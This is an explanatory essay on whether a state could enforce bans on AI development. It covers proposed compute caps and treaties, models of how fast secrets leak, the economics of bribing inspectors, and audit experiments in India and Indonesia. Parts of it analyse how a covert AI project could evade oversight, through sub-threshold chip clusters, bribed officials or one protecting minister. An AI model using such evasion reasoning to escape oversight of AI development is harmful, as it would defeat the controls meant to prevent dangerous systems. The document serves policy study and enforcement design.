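# Can a state be trusted to police restrictions on AI development? Corruption, informers and the limits of enforcement

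## What would be policed, and the argument over who can police it

Restrictions on AI development are laws or treaties that forbid some kinds of training, research or chip use, or allow them only under supervision. They apply to the building of an AI system, whereas ordinary product rules govern what a company may sell and how a customer may use it. Their supporters mostly worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, which its makers might be unable to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement of late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

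People disagree about whether a state can be trusted to enforce a ban. Some argue that an honest state could, because a covert project (an organised effort to do the banned work in secret) needs many people. Engineers, guards, chip suppliers and local officials all learn something about it, and any of them may inform. Critics reply that officials take bribes, and that a state powerful enough to catch everyone would itself be dangerous.

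### Counting chips and counting ideas

Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. These steps are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the processing power is called compute. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, propose making training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is low, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, used roughly four and five times that amount.

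They would also ban any concentration of chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same chip limit and gives the peak speed of such a cluster. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four years at a more realistic half of peak speed. They would pass 10²² in a week or two. The owner of a legal, unregistered cluster would therefore struggle to break the outright ban but could enter the supervised band within two weeks. Counting chips would not reveal this, so the state would depend on honest declarations or on someone reporting it.

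Above that scale, chips are close to ideal for a regulator. Frontier training takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and they draw a lot of power. They also come through a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. All this makes verification, which means gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping the rules, at least imaginable.

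Research is much harder to define, and the drafters would rather not restrict it. They do so because a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the unregistered 16-chip cluster could train it in nine days at peak speed.

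The book's treaty text would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods, training spread over many small machines, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. *Why a research ban?*, a page of online answers accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. None of this work can be put on a register, but inspectors can watch the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they propose interviews, intelligence gathering and programmes for whistleblowers (informers whom the law protects or rewards). The treaty text adds embedded auditors and monitoring of where former researchers work and live.

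The wording of a restriction also affects whether it can be enforced. A lawyer's forum post of September 2025, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects to proposals that would outlaw whatever AI "could lead to human extinction", since such a rule would take effect only once nobody was left to enforce it. Nuclear treaties use measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The post predicts that lawmakers will turn to compute as the nearest equivalent, and that company lawyers will start looking for gaps within about a week. Informers need clear lines as much as courts do. A technician who finds an undeclared hall of chips can recognise a violation, but a researcher who watches a colleague make training 10 percent cheaper may not know whether that is a crime.

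### Three proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ceiling on AI training, with a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Three later proposals give more detail on enforcement and differ on who would do the policing.

Under an agreement that MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit together on an executive council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. Intelligence services and domestic police would first find the existing chips, and inspectors would then monitor how the owners use them. The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt their projects. The researchers say that the political will for this does not exist.

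The book's treaty text relies more on an international body, a new agency that would answer to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States would have 120 days to move every large cluster into declared facilities and would update their registers every 90 days. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. Each state would also need a domestic agency to penalise researchers who break the rules. As a last resort, the text permits sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they call their numbers guesses.

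The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the US and Chinese governments would take joint control of new chips, trace the old ones (98.5 percent of them, by the group's estimate) and move everything into data centres that both sides audit. Training would continue under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a friendly account by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, the two governments would halt AI progress in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and delay superintelligence until about 2040.

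Plan A has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of the plan. It also treats ideas in almost the opposite way from the other two, since it would require researchers to publish, whereas the treaty text would forbid them to. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of the team defends this requirement, arguing that gagging researchers would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Informers would have to report the research itself under a ban, but under a duty to publish they would have to report that someone was keeping it secret.

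All three assume a willing government. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this assumption is the central mistake of Plan A, and reports that its authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

### The rules in force

As of December 2026, no binding rule anywhere appears to cap the size of a training run or forbid research towards superintelligence. In late September Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still asking governments for a prohibition. The same month Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal work on AI.

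Some binding rules do exist in related areas. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using certain systems, among them social scoring and AI that manipulates people to their harm. But as the lawyer points out in the post, a company may still build one in-house, and the penalty for breaking the rule is mainly a fine after the fact. United States export controls forbid selling AI chips to certain buyers or countries without a licence, but they leave an approved buyer largely free to train what it likes.

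Talks on autonomous weapons give little encouragement for a treaty on AI development. On 21 November 2026 the 128 member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord on such weapons by 2028. Nearly 100 of them had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes that the convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) observes that the eventual rules may be optional. Battlefield weapons differ from training runs in a data centre, but the United States and Russia both have nuclear arsenals and permanent seats on the Security Council, and any treaty on AI development would need at least one of them.

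### The argument in four premises

The case for trusting an honest state with this job seems to have no founding text. People make it in pieces, in forum threads and question-and-answer pages, usually with a step missing. In full it runs like this:

1. A dangerous AI project needs many insiders.
2. At least one of them will inform, provided that informing is safe or pays.
3. Enforcers, the officials who detect, inspect and punish violations, act on the report.
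4. They stop the project before it produces the dangerous system.

The state in question is non-corrupt, meaning that its enforcers mostly cannot be bribed or ordered to look away. That is a matter of degree, and so is the strength of the chain. If each of the four premises holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain holds about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That would be a very high clear-up rate for ordinary crime, and it would probably deter most people. It looks much worse if a single violator's success could kill everyone, as the treaty drafters believe.

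The best-known informal version of the argument is the book's answer on research bans. It guesses that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and says police and intelligence agencies could handle the remaining 0.1 percent. It doesn't explain how the agencies would find that remainder, and it omits premises 1 and 2. Taken at face value, the guessed percentage leaves between a handful and a few dozen of the people whom Scher and colleagues think capable of the work. That may be fewer than a serious project needs, but perhaps not by much. A note to the book's treaty text cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. If the indispensable core is that small, the "many insiders" of premise 1 have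 to come from the people around it, such as those who pour the concrete and deliver the chips.

Supporters of a ban have also argued in forum debates that big AI companies are few and easy to inspect, that their researchers are rich, respected and have a lot to lose, and that the field would suit undercover policing. They expect rival firms to watch each other too, since a cheat gains an unfair advantage. One supporter admitted that all this depends on the work staying expensive, and that if a dangerous system ever cost less than $100 million, policy would probably not help.

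The sceptics' best example in those threads is the American moratorium on funding gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a virus more dangerous. According to one participant, the funding agency decided that a leading scientist's work did not meet the definition and kept funding it. If this is right, premise 3 failed without bribery or secrecy, because an official with discretion over the definition allowed work that everybody knew about.

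### Two objections and three violators

The first objection is that enforcers can be bought. It targets premise 3 but also weakens premise 2, because an insider who suspects that the project is paying the inspector will keep quiet. Officials can also be swayed without money. Algorism, an advocacy essay written with AI assistance, argues that under Plan A someone must still decide whether an anomaly in the compute records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Whoever decides may prefer the more convenient answer, even if they would never take a bribe.

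The second objection is that a state able to catch violators could also use its informers, inspectors and lists of researchers for other purposes. This could be true even if all four premises hold. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their scheme could serve an authoritarian government, but they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

How much force either objection has depends on who is breaking the law, and the debate often slides between three quite different violators.

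The argument fits a private group best. Such a group has to hide its existence and get chips without attracting attention, and the police have no stake in its success. In this case "non-corrupt" has its everyday meaning, and an informer can go to the police.

A known company's location is no secret, but it may hide the nature of a particular training run, which an insider can expose. More likely, the company will keep to the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, as the lawyer's post predicts, and then the insider has nothing illegal to report. A rich company also has means of influence that a criminal gang lacks, such as lobbying and the prospect of a well-paid job for the inspector.

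The state itself is the hardest violator to police. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to their agreement, along with countries that never join. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. When a government is the violator, premise 3 fails at home, because the official who receives the report works for that government. Honest officials don't solve this, since a scrupulous civil servant who refuses bribes but follows lawful-looking orders is well suited to running a secret programme. The report has to reach a foreign government or an international agency, which is why the book's treaty text includes anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers. Premise 4 then depends on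 inspections and sanctions by other states.

No country has yet enforced a ban on AI development, so most of the evidence on the four premises comes from other fields. Only the export controls on AI chips test enforcers against the actual goods and money that a ban would involve. Premise 1 depends on how many people know the secret and on the leak rate, the chance that one insider exposes it in a given year. Formal models show how the two combine, and the histories of secret weapons programmes test how accurate those models are. Premise 2 can be tested against laboratory experiments on leniency (lighter punishment for a participant who reports a shared offence) and the records of schemes that pay or protect informers. For premise 3, the evidence comes from bribery experiments and the long history of bans on goods that are profitable to make. Premise 4 depends on whether a hidden AI project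 would be detected before it was finished, so it needs technical estimates of how long such a project could run, along with the dates at which outsiders found the weapons programmes. The histories of informer states and abusive policing provide evidence on the danger of the enforcing state itself.

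## Models of secrecy and bribery

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the idea that a secret shared by many people cannot last. Grimes wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need so many participants that one of them would have talked by now. A government hoping to catch a covert AI project relies on much the same idea, so the model bears directly on the first two premises. Economists have studied the third premise since the 1970s, asking what it costs to bribe an official and what a state must spend to prevent it.

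### How fast a secret leaks

Grimes assumes that every insider has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in any one year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak ends it. With N insiders, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. He treats that figure as the average number of fatal leaks per year and lets them arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. The chance L that the secret is out by year t is then:

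L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Suppose a covert project has 1,000 insiders and needs five years. At the lowest leak rate Grimes derives, about 4 in a million per insider per year, the chance of a leak in any year is 0.4 percent and the chance of exposure over the five years is about 2 percent. If the leak rate is 1 in 1,000 instead, those chances rise to 63 percent and about 96 percent.

The table gives the chance of exposure within five years for other sizes. The first two leak rates are Grimes's lowest and highest estimates, and the third is only an illustration.

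| Insiders | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million | p = 1,000 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% | 99% |

At the lowest rate, even a group of 10,000 people has about a four in five chance of keeping the secret for five years. Headcount alone does not expose a project, so premise 1 (many insiders) gives the argument little support without premise 2 (somebody informs).

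Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". His lowest leak rate hardly supports this, since at that rate 1,000 insiders would take about 170 years to reach a 50 percent chance of exposure. His conclusion depends partly on a strict standard, which allows no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure. By that standard, he finds that about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years and about 1,250 for ten. A criminal group or a government that badly wanted a superintelligence would probably accept a much larger risk.

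One defect of the formula is that the yearly figure inside the brackets can never exceed 1. Even if every insider were certain to talk within the year, the formula would put the chance of exposure in the first year at only 63 percent. Multiplying the chances of silence directly gives a chance of exposure of 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). This raises the 96 percent above to 99.3 percent and leaves the 2 percent unchanged, so the difference matters only for large, leaky projects.

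Grimes fixed the other defect himself. The original formula is right only when the number of insiders stays constant. When he let insiders die or leave, some of his curves rose and then fell, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Five weeks later, *Correction* (2016) replaced the simple product with an integral over time, so that the curves only rise. Grimes left his conclusions unchanged because his main results assumed a constant number of insiders.

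A covert AI project would presumably begin with a few planners and add builders and technicians later, so the corrected version applies. When leaks are rare, the integral is roughly p times the number of person-years spent knowing the secret. Two hundred people who know for five years carry about the same risk as 1,000 people who know for one. Slowing a project down therefore helps the enforcer as much as increasing its staff does. This gives a reason to limit chips that doesn't depend on counting them, because a group with fewer chips must keep its secret for longer.

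### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes took his leak rates from three scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme that the US National Security Agency had run for about six years. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had spent 25 years withholding penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI, about six years after the bureau learned of it.

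For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. The result was 4.09 in a million for PRISM (30,000 people), 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee (6,700 people) and 245 in a million for the FBI case (500 people). The FBI figure is 60 times the PRISM figure.

The estimates of p for PRISM and Tuskegee match closely, but both rely on very rough headcounts. Grimes used the entire NSA staff of 30,000 for PRISM and, because he could not find historical numbers, the modern Public Health Service's whole officer corps of 6,700 for Tuskegee. He deliberately chose large headcounts because a larger N yields a smaller p, and he wanted to show that conspiracies would fail even under assumptions that favored them.

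Assuming that all the NSA's staff knew about PRISM is sensible for debunking a hoax, but it is little help to police who want a realistic estimate. If only 1,000 of the staff knew, p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, would be about 123 in a million, and the chance of exposing a 1,000-person project within five years would rise from 2 percent to 44 percent.

The choice of cases pushes the estimate the other way, since all three secrets came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so nobody knows what share of conspiracies fail. Some large weapons programmes certainly stayed secret for years. Grimes admits that his sample may bias p upwards, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this. He may be right, but nobody has measured either error.

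The assumption of even odds is arbitrary too. If the NSA had only a one-in-ten chance of a leak like Snowden's, the same calculation gives a leak rate about seven times lower.

Hagen, a philosopher, also objects that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, so anyone could have read about the study. Snowden took extraordinary personal risks and planned his disclosure carefully. It is hard to infer from these cases what an ordinary engineer or guard would do.

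### Who knows, and who listens

Dentith and Orr (2018), in *Secrecy and Conspiracy*, object that Grimes treats everybody in an organisation as equally informed. The people at the top can divide a plan into steps that each look innocent to the person doing them, so some contributors never realise they are part of a secret. On this view, N should count only those who understand enough to give the secret away.

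The results depend heavily on how many people are assumed to know the secret. For the moon-landing hoax, Grimes uses NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 and finds that the chance of exposure would pass 95 percent in under four years. Hagen thinks perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed such a hoax. With 411 insiders, the same formula gives nearly 1,800 years. Soviet astronomers tracked the landings and had every reason to expose a fake, which is better evidence than the formula that the landings were real.

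For restrictions on AI development, N therefore depends partly on how legislators write the law. An electrician can recognise an undeclared hall of chips but not a forbidden line of research, so a chip limit creates more potential informers than a research ban, even for the same project.

Dentith and Orr think an organisation's structure matters more than its size in keeping a secret. Volkswagen cheated on environmental tests for six years before the public found out in 2015, and no senior manager or engineer gave the secret away. Everyone involved answered to one management, which controlled who learned what and where complaints went. Dentith and Orr expect a plot that crosses several organisations to leak sooner, even if it has few members, because nobody controls every organisation. One company is weak evidence for a general rule, and they don't quantify it.

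Still, the distinction fits violators of an AI ban fairly well. A state or a large company may already have the chips, buildings and engineers under one management. A private group starting from nothing must deal with suppliers, a landlord and a power company, whose employees owe it no loyalty. The two projects could therefore leak at very different rates even if they had the same number of insiders.

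Colleagues also influence each other, but Grimes's model treats insiders as independent. People in the same project have the same pay, beliefs and fears, so they are likely to stay silent together or talk together. Suppose that half of all 1,000-person projects have a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, and that in the other half everyone is too loyal or too frightened ever to talk. The average leak rate is 1 in 2,000, which for independent insiders gives an 86 percent chance of exposure in five years. The true chance is 48 percent, because the silent half never leaks, however many people work there. Enforcers who estimated leak rates from the projects they had caught would have data only from the leaky half.

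The leak rate may also change over time. Grimes suggests that if conspirators began to disappear quickly, the rest would panic and the rate would climb. An organiser who purges suspected informers may therefore cause others to inform.

The assumption that matters most for premise 3 is that any leak is fatal, but Grimes's own sample contradicts it. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The six years in Grimes's data therefore mostly measure how long it took for somebody with power to listen, rather than how long it took an insider to speak. Buxtun's managers did not take his worries seriously either, and he went to the press.

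Hagen adds that leaks and confessions often fail to persuade anyone, partly because so many are false and it is hard to tell which to believe. The model can account for this with a lower leak rate. If enforcers act on one report in ten, a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 has the effect of 1 in 10,000, and the chance of exposure falls from 96 percent to 38 percent. The p that Grimes estimates therefore combines the insider's willingness to talk with the authorities' willingness to act.

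Exposure can also come too late. The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen takes up, observes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. At the FBI leak rate, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 66 percent chance of exposure over five years, but only about 20 percent if it finishes in one year.

### The price of an official

A report of a violation achieves nothing if the official who receives it has already been bribed to ignore it. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), the classic economic treatment of this problem, proposes two remedies. A state could pay its enforcers well and monitor them, so that a bribe is not worth the risk of losing the job. Alternatively, enforcers could become partners of the victims and share in the compensation they claim. The second remedy does not transfer easily to AI development,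 where a successful violation might harm everybody and leave nobody to pay compensation.

The first leads to a simple condition. Let R be what the job is worth to the official in future pay, pension and standing, over and above the next best job. Somebody offers a bribe b, and q is the chance that investigators find out, in which case the official loses both the job and the bribe. An official who refuses keeps R. One who accepts keeps R + b with probability 1 − q, and otherwise has nothing. The bribe is worth taking if:

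(1 − q)(R + b) > R, which rearranges to b > qR/(1 − q)

If q is 10 percent and R is $2 million, any bribe above about $222,000 is enough to corrupt the official. That is roughly the price of seven Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, and less than half the price of the 16-chip cluster at which MIRI's proposed limit begins. The bribe can be much smaller than the $2 million the job is worth because it only has to compensate the official for a one-in-ten chance of losing the job.

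Better detection raises the price faster than better pay does. Doubling R to $4 million doubles the price to $444,000, while doubling q to 20 percent raises it to $500,000. At q = 50 percent the official would want $2 million. An official close to retirement has little future salary left to lose, so R falls unless they would also lose their pension if convicted. Becker and Stigler allow for this by letting the government set pay separately for an earlier and a later period of service.

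*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) derives a more general version of the condition, which adds a reward r for reporting the violation. An official who takes the bribe gives up the reward, so the bribe must exceed (r + qR)/(1 − q). A reward of $1 million raises the minimum bribe in the example from $222,000 to $1.33 million. A reward raises the minimum bribe more than a punishment of the same size because the official is certain to receive the reward for reporting, but has only a one in ten chance of being punished for taking the bribe.

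But the violator may be able to pay much more. Polinsky and Shavell assume that if some bribe would leave both sides better off, they will agree on one. Suppose a covert project would lose $1 billion if the official reported it or if investigators discovered the bribe. If q, the chance of discovering the bribe, is 10 percent, the two sides' expected loss from bribery is about $100 million, compared with a certain loss of $1 billion from an honest report. The state would have to offer the official about $900 million to make every bribe the project could afford unattractive. Raising q alone would not help much unless investigators caught bribes almost every time.

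No government will pay its inspectors that much. Against a very rich violator, the state has to find officials who would refuse a bribe of any size, or ensure that one official's silence is not enough to hide the violation. Polinsky and Shavell's model does not allow for incorruptible officials, but bribery experiments can test whether they are common.

Their numerical example illustrates how much bribery can weaken an ordinary law. An offence carries a $10,000 fine and enforcers detect 11 percent of offenders, so the expected penalty is $1,100. When bribery is possible, an offender who is caught pays an official $7,000 instead of the fine. Officials also extort $7,000 from some innocent people by threatening to frame them, which makes obeying the law less attractive. Together, bribery and extortion reduce the effective deterrent to $539. The best available mixture of penalties and rewards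 raises it to $935, although offenders still pay bribes.

That is a decent result for an ordinary offence. Polinsky and Shavell count the offender's gain as part of social welfare, so they don't aim to prevent every violation, and a bribe still makes the offence more expensive. A ban on dangerous AI development is meant to prevent every violation. A rich project could pay the bribe and carry on, and premise 4 would then fail completely, however much the official charged.

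Rewards also tempt officials to invent violations. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a reward high enough to stop bribery usually makes it profitable to frame innocent people, and the best reward prevents either the framing or the bribery. In the example above, the best reward is only $638, which stops the framing. When they weaken the official's bargaining position and make opportunities for framing rarer, the best reward rises to $9,600, which stops the bribery instead.

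That suggests paying generously for reports of violations that are hard to fake. An official would struggle to plant a hall full of chips on an innocent company, but could accuse a researcher of working on a forbidden algorithm with little more than a notebook as evidence. High rewards therefore look much safer for enforcing the chip limit than the research ban.

Reducing bribery without ending it can weaken enforcement. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model an inspector who monitors pollution from a factory and may take bribes. They find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. The hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look for violations, and a penalty that only makes bribes less profitable weakens that reason. Mookherjee and Png would still eliminate bribery, because they find it an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, but as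 Polinsky and Shavell note, they reach that conclusion by assuming that fines can be as large as necessary.

In practice, there is a limit to what an official can lose. A data-centre inspector might respond to a crackdown on corruption by visiting fewer data centres. An anti-corruption unit would find nothing wrong, because the inspector takes no money.

These results also depend on whether the people who catch corrupt officials can themselves be bribed. Polinsky and Shavell assume, for simplicity, that they can't. Corruption among these investigators would lower the price of bribing everyone below them. If a project could buy half of the investigators, q would fall from 10 percent to 5, and the price of the official in the first example would drop from $222,000 to about $105,000.

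### Ten inspectors or one minister

A covert project may need several officials to ignore it, for example at customs, at the power regulator and in the local police. Suppose it has to bribe ten officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that all ten accept is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If one senior official can protect the project instead, and has the same 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance of success is 80 percent.

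Bribing one senior protector need not cost more than bribing ten junior officials. If the protector's job is worth $20 million, ten times as much as a junior official's, the condition above gives a price of $2.2 million, about the same as for ten juniors at $222,000 each. Even a protector with a 50 percent chance of refusing would be a far better bet than the ten juniors.

These figures assume that everyone who refuses a bribe reports it, but many honest people would refuse and keep quiet. If half of those who refused kept quiet, and the project could find somebody else each time, its chance of bribing someone in all ten places would rise from 11 percent to 31 percent. Officials in one department also influence each other, as insiders do, so where everybody takes bribes, bribing ten people may not be much harder than bribing one.

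Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that the structure of government strongly affects how much corruption there is. They find very high levels under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. In what they call centralised corruption, officials coordinate their bribes, and the payer can be sure of getting what they paid for. When corruption is decentralised, several officials each charge separately, and paying one does not stop another, or even the same one, from asking for more.

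A simple calculation shows what happens when officials don't coordinate their bribes. Suppose the values firms place on a permit are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. A single boss who controls the permit makes the most money by charging $500,000, which half the firms pay. If ten officials must each approve the permit, and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, they charge about $91,000 apiece. Only one firm in eleven pays the total of $909,000, so the officials together collect less than the boss would, despite charging more.

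Economists usually treat this as a reason to prefer centralised corruption, because they have useful businesses in mind. For an activity that the law rightly forbids, the preference reverses, because having to pay ten uncoordinated bribe-takers is a serious obstacle to the violator, and a single reliable protector would remove it.

If so, a country with widespread petty bribery could be a harder place to run a covert AI project than an otherwise clean country where one minister takes bribes. But widespread bribery may also help conceal the project, since officials who refuse a bribe may see no point in reporting it and an informer may have nobody to go to. The comparison still shows a weakness in defining a non-corrupt state as one whose enforcers mostly cannot be bought, because the average official's honesty matters less than how few people must stay silent to protect the project.

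The same count applies to the officials who receive reports. If one protector controls the only office that takes informers' reports, a project that has bought that protector is safe however many insiders talk. It survives 80 percent of the time, even if the chance of a leak is 96 percent. If informers can choose among three offices that do not answer to each other, the project has to buy all three, and its chance of survival falls to 51 percent. But each new office also adds officials who might extort money or frame people.

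Extra domestic offices would not help against a covert project run by the state itself. The state's leaders control both the investigators and the inspectors, so q is close to zero, and informers would need a way to report abroad.

Under these models, someone assessing an enforcement scheme should therefore ask how long people must keep the secret, how likely each of them is to talk, how likely officials are to listen, and how few of those officials a violator would have to bribe. The models cannot supply these values. Pay scales give a rough idea of R, and an organisation chart may show how many officials have to agree. The leak rate is much harder to estimate, since Grimes's three cases alone put it anywhere between 4 and 245 in a million. Researchers can at least investigate the chance that an official refuses a bribe, or that a participant reports a shared offence, by offering people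 money in a laboratory and observing what they do.

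## Experiments on bribery, auditing and informing

Economists have tested several of these ideas by changing the rules for some people, chosen at random, and leaving everyone else under the old ones. Field trials involve working inspectors and real theft, while laboratory experiments usually have students play a simplified game for small sums. None of the experiments below involves AI, but random assignment gives them an advantage over most other evidence on corruption, because it rules out the possibility that honest places chose better rules.

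### Who pays the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that changed this for 233 of 473 factories, most of them in textiles.

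At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $960) from a central pool. Independent experts then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' visits, typically within a week. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate third of auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, a factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, which was less than it cost to take the measurements. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, auditors reported that 7 percent of the comparison plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59 percent. Even if every reported violation was real, 56 percent of the plants with a clean report were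 also over the limit, so a clean report was almost worthless as evidence of compliance.

The reform cut the share of readings that falsely showed compliance from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately at the plants that could neither choose nor pay them. This suggests that honesty depends partly on who pays inspectors and who checks their work, so a government can get better reports without having to find unusually honest inspectors.

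The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, such as closure, which the regulator reserves for extreme violations.

The trial cannot identify which change produced the results, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all at once. The changes also did not stop firms from ignoring the system, since about three plants in ten in both groups submitted no audit report, and many of them went unpunished. The regulator approved the reform in 2012 but, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, did not introduce it until January 2015.

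A declared data centre is roughly like a Gujarat factory, with a known address and an owner who wants a favourable report. The researchers estimated that honest audits cost about $580 more per plant per year. Auditing a data centre would cost far more, but there are few large ones and their owners are rich, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The trial's findings are much less useful against a covert project, which will not be on any auditor's list.

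### What an inspection achieves

Duflo and her colleagues also tested whether more frequent government inspections would help. They took 961 plants in Gujarat and raised inspections at half of them from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations for violations more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.35 per plant, and threats of closure nearly doubled. Actual closures, disconnections and other expensive penalties hardly changed. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

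Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, blame poor targeting, because the trial allocated the extra visits at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest, while half of all plants got less than one. In the paper's simulations, which are based on the trial, inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

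A good argument for informers is that they can narrow the search. The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for 20 challenge inspections a year. If a covert project could be in any of 1,000 buildings, inspecting 20 at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If an informer narrowed the list to 20 buildings, inspectors would almost certainly find it.

But an official who chooses which sites to inspect can also skip one, and a violator would pay well for that. A regulator could guard against this by choosing most sites itself and drawing the rest at random. If the draw covered a tenth of all known sites each year, a site protected by a corrupt official would still have a 41 percent chance of being inspected within five years.

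The best evidence on how the probability of an audit affects corruption comes from 608 villages in Java, each about to build a gravel road with roughly $8,800 of public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, arranged for officials in 283 of these villages to hear in advance that the government's audit agency would definitely audit the project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

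To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Other surveyors collected local prices and wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7 percent of the cost to 19.2 percent. Other analyses of the data give reductions of 5 to 9 percentage points, and the smallest could be due to chance. At about $335 per village, the audits probably cost less than the theft they prevented.

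Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when every official knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found faults in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts. They hardly ever found proof of theft that would stand up in court. If auditors visit every project but only one visit in ten leads to punishment, the official's chance of losing the job (q in the bribery models) is still only 10 percent.

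The size of the punishment also seems to have mattered. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6 percent.

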